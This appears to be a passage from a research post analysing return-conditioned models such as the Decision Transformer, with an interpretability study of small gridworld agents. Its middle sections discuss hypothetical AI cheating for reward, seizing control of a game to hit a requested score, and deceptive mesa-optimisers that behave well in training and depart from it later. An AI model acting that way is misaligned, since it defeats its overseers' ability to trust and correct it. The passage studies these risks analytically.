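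*Planning Transformer* (2024) offers indirect evidence that policies that predict actions one at a time don't plan well internally. The model generates a short plan of its future path before it acts, and the path it then takes closely matches the plan. Removing the plan lowered its score in every environment tested. If the network had already been planning well internally, generating an explicit plan should have helped less. But the plan also gives the network an extra training signal, which could explain part of the gain.

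### Simulators and agents

In Steiner's view, reinforcement learning from human feedback turns a language model into an agent that prefers some of the possible texts and picks words to steer towards them. Conditioning instead trains a simulator, which learns to predict many different sorts of agents. He therefore expects conditioning to preserve variety, while an agent eliminates any variation that could reduce its reward.

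A perfectly trained "agent" and a perfectly trained "simulator" can give identical outputs, because the ideal result of reward training with a KL penalty is the exponential tilt, which is also the result of conditioning on Levine's optimality variable. Steiner allows for this by limiting his contrast to weak penalties, where reward training concentrates on the very highest scores. But then the contrast is largely about how strongly each method selects. Any remaining difference in kind must come from how real networks learn and how they behave in situations their training didn't cover.

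A comment on a post by gwern, a writer on AI, argues that a model trained to predict offline data should be less goal-directed than one trained by reinforcing its own samples, because it mostly has to cover all the possibilities. But it still has to simulate goal-directed agents to predict them well. Repeated rounds of training on selected outputs would then make the model more goal-directed and its outputs less varied.

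#### The dispute under Marks's post

The most detailed argument about this is in the comments on *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*. Marks claimed that harmful strategies would spread slowly in an agent that keeps imitating the best episodes in its own record. A commenter replied that such an agent learns a model of its environment, so a single success could change its behaviour, just as a rat that finds food in a new arm of a maze may go straight there the next time.

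Marks replied that training shouldn't produce a policy that always cheats. Suppose the agent remembers 10,000 episodes, and in one of them it found a way to cheat for a huge reward. The top 5% is 500 episodes, including that one, and the agent didn't cheat in the other 499. A policy that always cheated would predict those 499 very badly.

The commenter objected that an agent aiming at a moderate score might have its own reasons to cheat. Ordinary play can miss the target in either direction, but an agent that first took complete control of the game could "bleed itself" down to exactly the requested score, with certainty. Asking for a modest return would then encourage the agent to seek power.

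Marks replied that this confuses two policies. One picks whatever makes the requested return most likely. The other, which the Online Decision Transformer learns, behaves like past episodes that got that return. In symbols, the difference is

$$\arg\max_a P(g \mid s,a) \qquad\text{versus}\qquad P(a \mid s,g) \;\propto\; P(a \mid s)\,P(g \mid s,a).$$

Suppose ordinary play hits the requested score 4% of the time, and seizing control always hits it but occurs in only one episode in a million. The first policy always seizes control. The second does so in about one episode in 40,000, because it weights actions by their base probability P(a | s).

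Marks is right about the training objective. The commenter's premise also fits the Trajectory Transformer better than the Decision Transformer, which isn't trained to predict the environment. But the defence depends on cheating having a low base probability, and repeated rounds of imitating the top 5% can quickly raise it. Marks also concedes that the reply works less well when the agent draws its targets with an exponential preference for high reward, because it would soon target the cheater's score.

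#### Planners that nobody asked for

Marks accepts that the network might contain a planner. It might predict people by planning three actions ahead in a human-like model of the world. If a small error made it plan four actions ahead instead, its behaviour could shift in a direction that people wouldn't expect, though Marks thinks four steps of human-like planning would probably still look fairly normal. If the network does plan, it should plan to show typical behaviour for the requested return, not to get as much reward as possible. The commenter adds that a large model could also plan by writing out its reasoning before it acts.

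A worse possibility is a deceptive mesa-optimiser. A mesa-optimiser is a learned system that itself optimises for some goal, and a deceptive one behaves well in training because that serves a different goal of its own. Marks says that generative modelling doesn't address this problem, and that how likely it is may depend on the architecture. The reply to the commenter doesn't address it either, because it describes the policy that training aims for, and a deceptive system could match that policy on all the training data and depart from it later.

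### Changing the requested return

One way to test these positions is to change the request and watch how the behaviour changes. The earlier example, in which no target return could make the model reliably choose the better action, suits this test. Action 1 gives 1 point 90% of the time, action 2 gives 1 point 10% of the time, and the behaviour policy took action 2 in 90% of cases.

| Request | A policy that prefers the surest way to the request | A policy that imitates episodes with that return |
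|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Action 1, always | Action 1, 50% of the time |
| 0 points | Action 2, always | Action 2, 99% of the time |
| 1 point, if the data had used both actions equally | Action 1, always | Action 1, 90% of the time |

Asking for 0 points does little to distinguish the two accounts, but asking for 1 point does distinguish them. So does changing the mix of behaviour in the data while keeping the rewards the same, because a preference for the return wouldn't depend on what other people usually did. In Yang and colleagues' experiment on the first case, the return-conditioned network behaved as an imitator would.

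Most published tests can't distinguish an agent that prefers the requested return from one that copies episodes that achieved it. If one of two actions always reaches the requested return and the other never does, both agents pick the first. The close match between requested and achieved returns on LunarLander is therefore consistent with either account.

Even the two-action result has limited scope, because a single choice requires no planning. In a longer task, a model that imitates skilled people may take another road when the usual one is closed, as they would. In a sense the model is then pursuing a goal, but the goal comes from the behaviour it imitates. A different request can make the model imitate someone who failed instead.

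### Two small models from the inside

In *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, Joseph Bloom and Paul Colognese examined the internals of a return-conditioned network to see how the requested return changes its behaviour. Their model moves through a small grid with randomly moving obstacles. It scores up to 1 point for reaching the goal square, and less the longer it takes. If it hits a wall or an obstacle, it loses 1 point and the episode ends.

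| Requested return | Walls | Obstacles | Goal square |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Avoids | Doesn't avoid | Avoids |
| 0 | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids |
| 0.9 | Avoids | Avoids | Enters |

The top row is the most informative. The surest way to get −1 is to walk into the nearest wall, which can't move away, but the model doesn't do this. This is evidence against a preference for the requested return, and it would be consistent with imitation if most of the recorded failures were collisions with obstacles. The encoding could also explain the behavior, because Bloom had represented the objects as plain numbers, which by itself strongly biased the network away from walls.

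Requesting returns between 0 and 1 worked poorly. In a reply to a reader, Bloom discusses the model's tendency to get about 0.8 when asked for 0.3. A system that aimed at 0.3 would reach the goal slowly, and so would one that imitated slow episodes well. The data contained few slow episodes, and the network seems to have learned a rough switch between failing and succeeding.

Its internal workings look like a switch as well. Bloom and Colognese describe rules that map the requested return and a feature of the scene, such as an obstacle straight ahead, to an action. When they disabled one of the network's two attention heads, the model walked into obstacles even when asked for 0.9. Disabling the other made it enter the goal from above when asked for −1, but to make it enter from the left they had to disable a different component. So no single component made the network avoid the goal in every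 situation. They call the work a proof of concept, and the model had one layer and saw only the current step, which leaves little room for planning.

Bloom's next model, described in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator*, had three layers and a memory of nine steps. It was shown a ball or a key at the start, then had to walk down a corridor and turn towards the matching object. With a target return of 0.9 it went to the matching object, and with a target of 0 it went to the wrong one. The training data came from one skilled agent, which acted almost normally in a third of the episodes and much more randomly in the rest. When Bloom set the target to 0 and moved the model off its usual route, its choices became much less certain, and it gave some probability to pointless actions such as dropping things. This erratic behaviour would be expected from a model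 of the more random agent, whereas a system trying to fail would have no reason for it.

In one of the four layouts, the model's behaviour is harder to explain. When asked for a return of 0, it turns towards the wrong object 88% of the time, so it has information about which object is wrong. When asked for 0.9 in the same position, it is unsure, and its most likely actions turn it around to look at the instruction again before it goes to the right object. A planner with one model of the world and an adjustable goal should have been about equally sure in both cases. Separate routines learned for high and low returns would explain the difference better, but Bloom had not yet found the circuit responsible.
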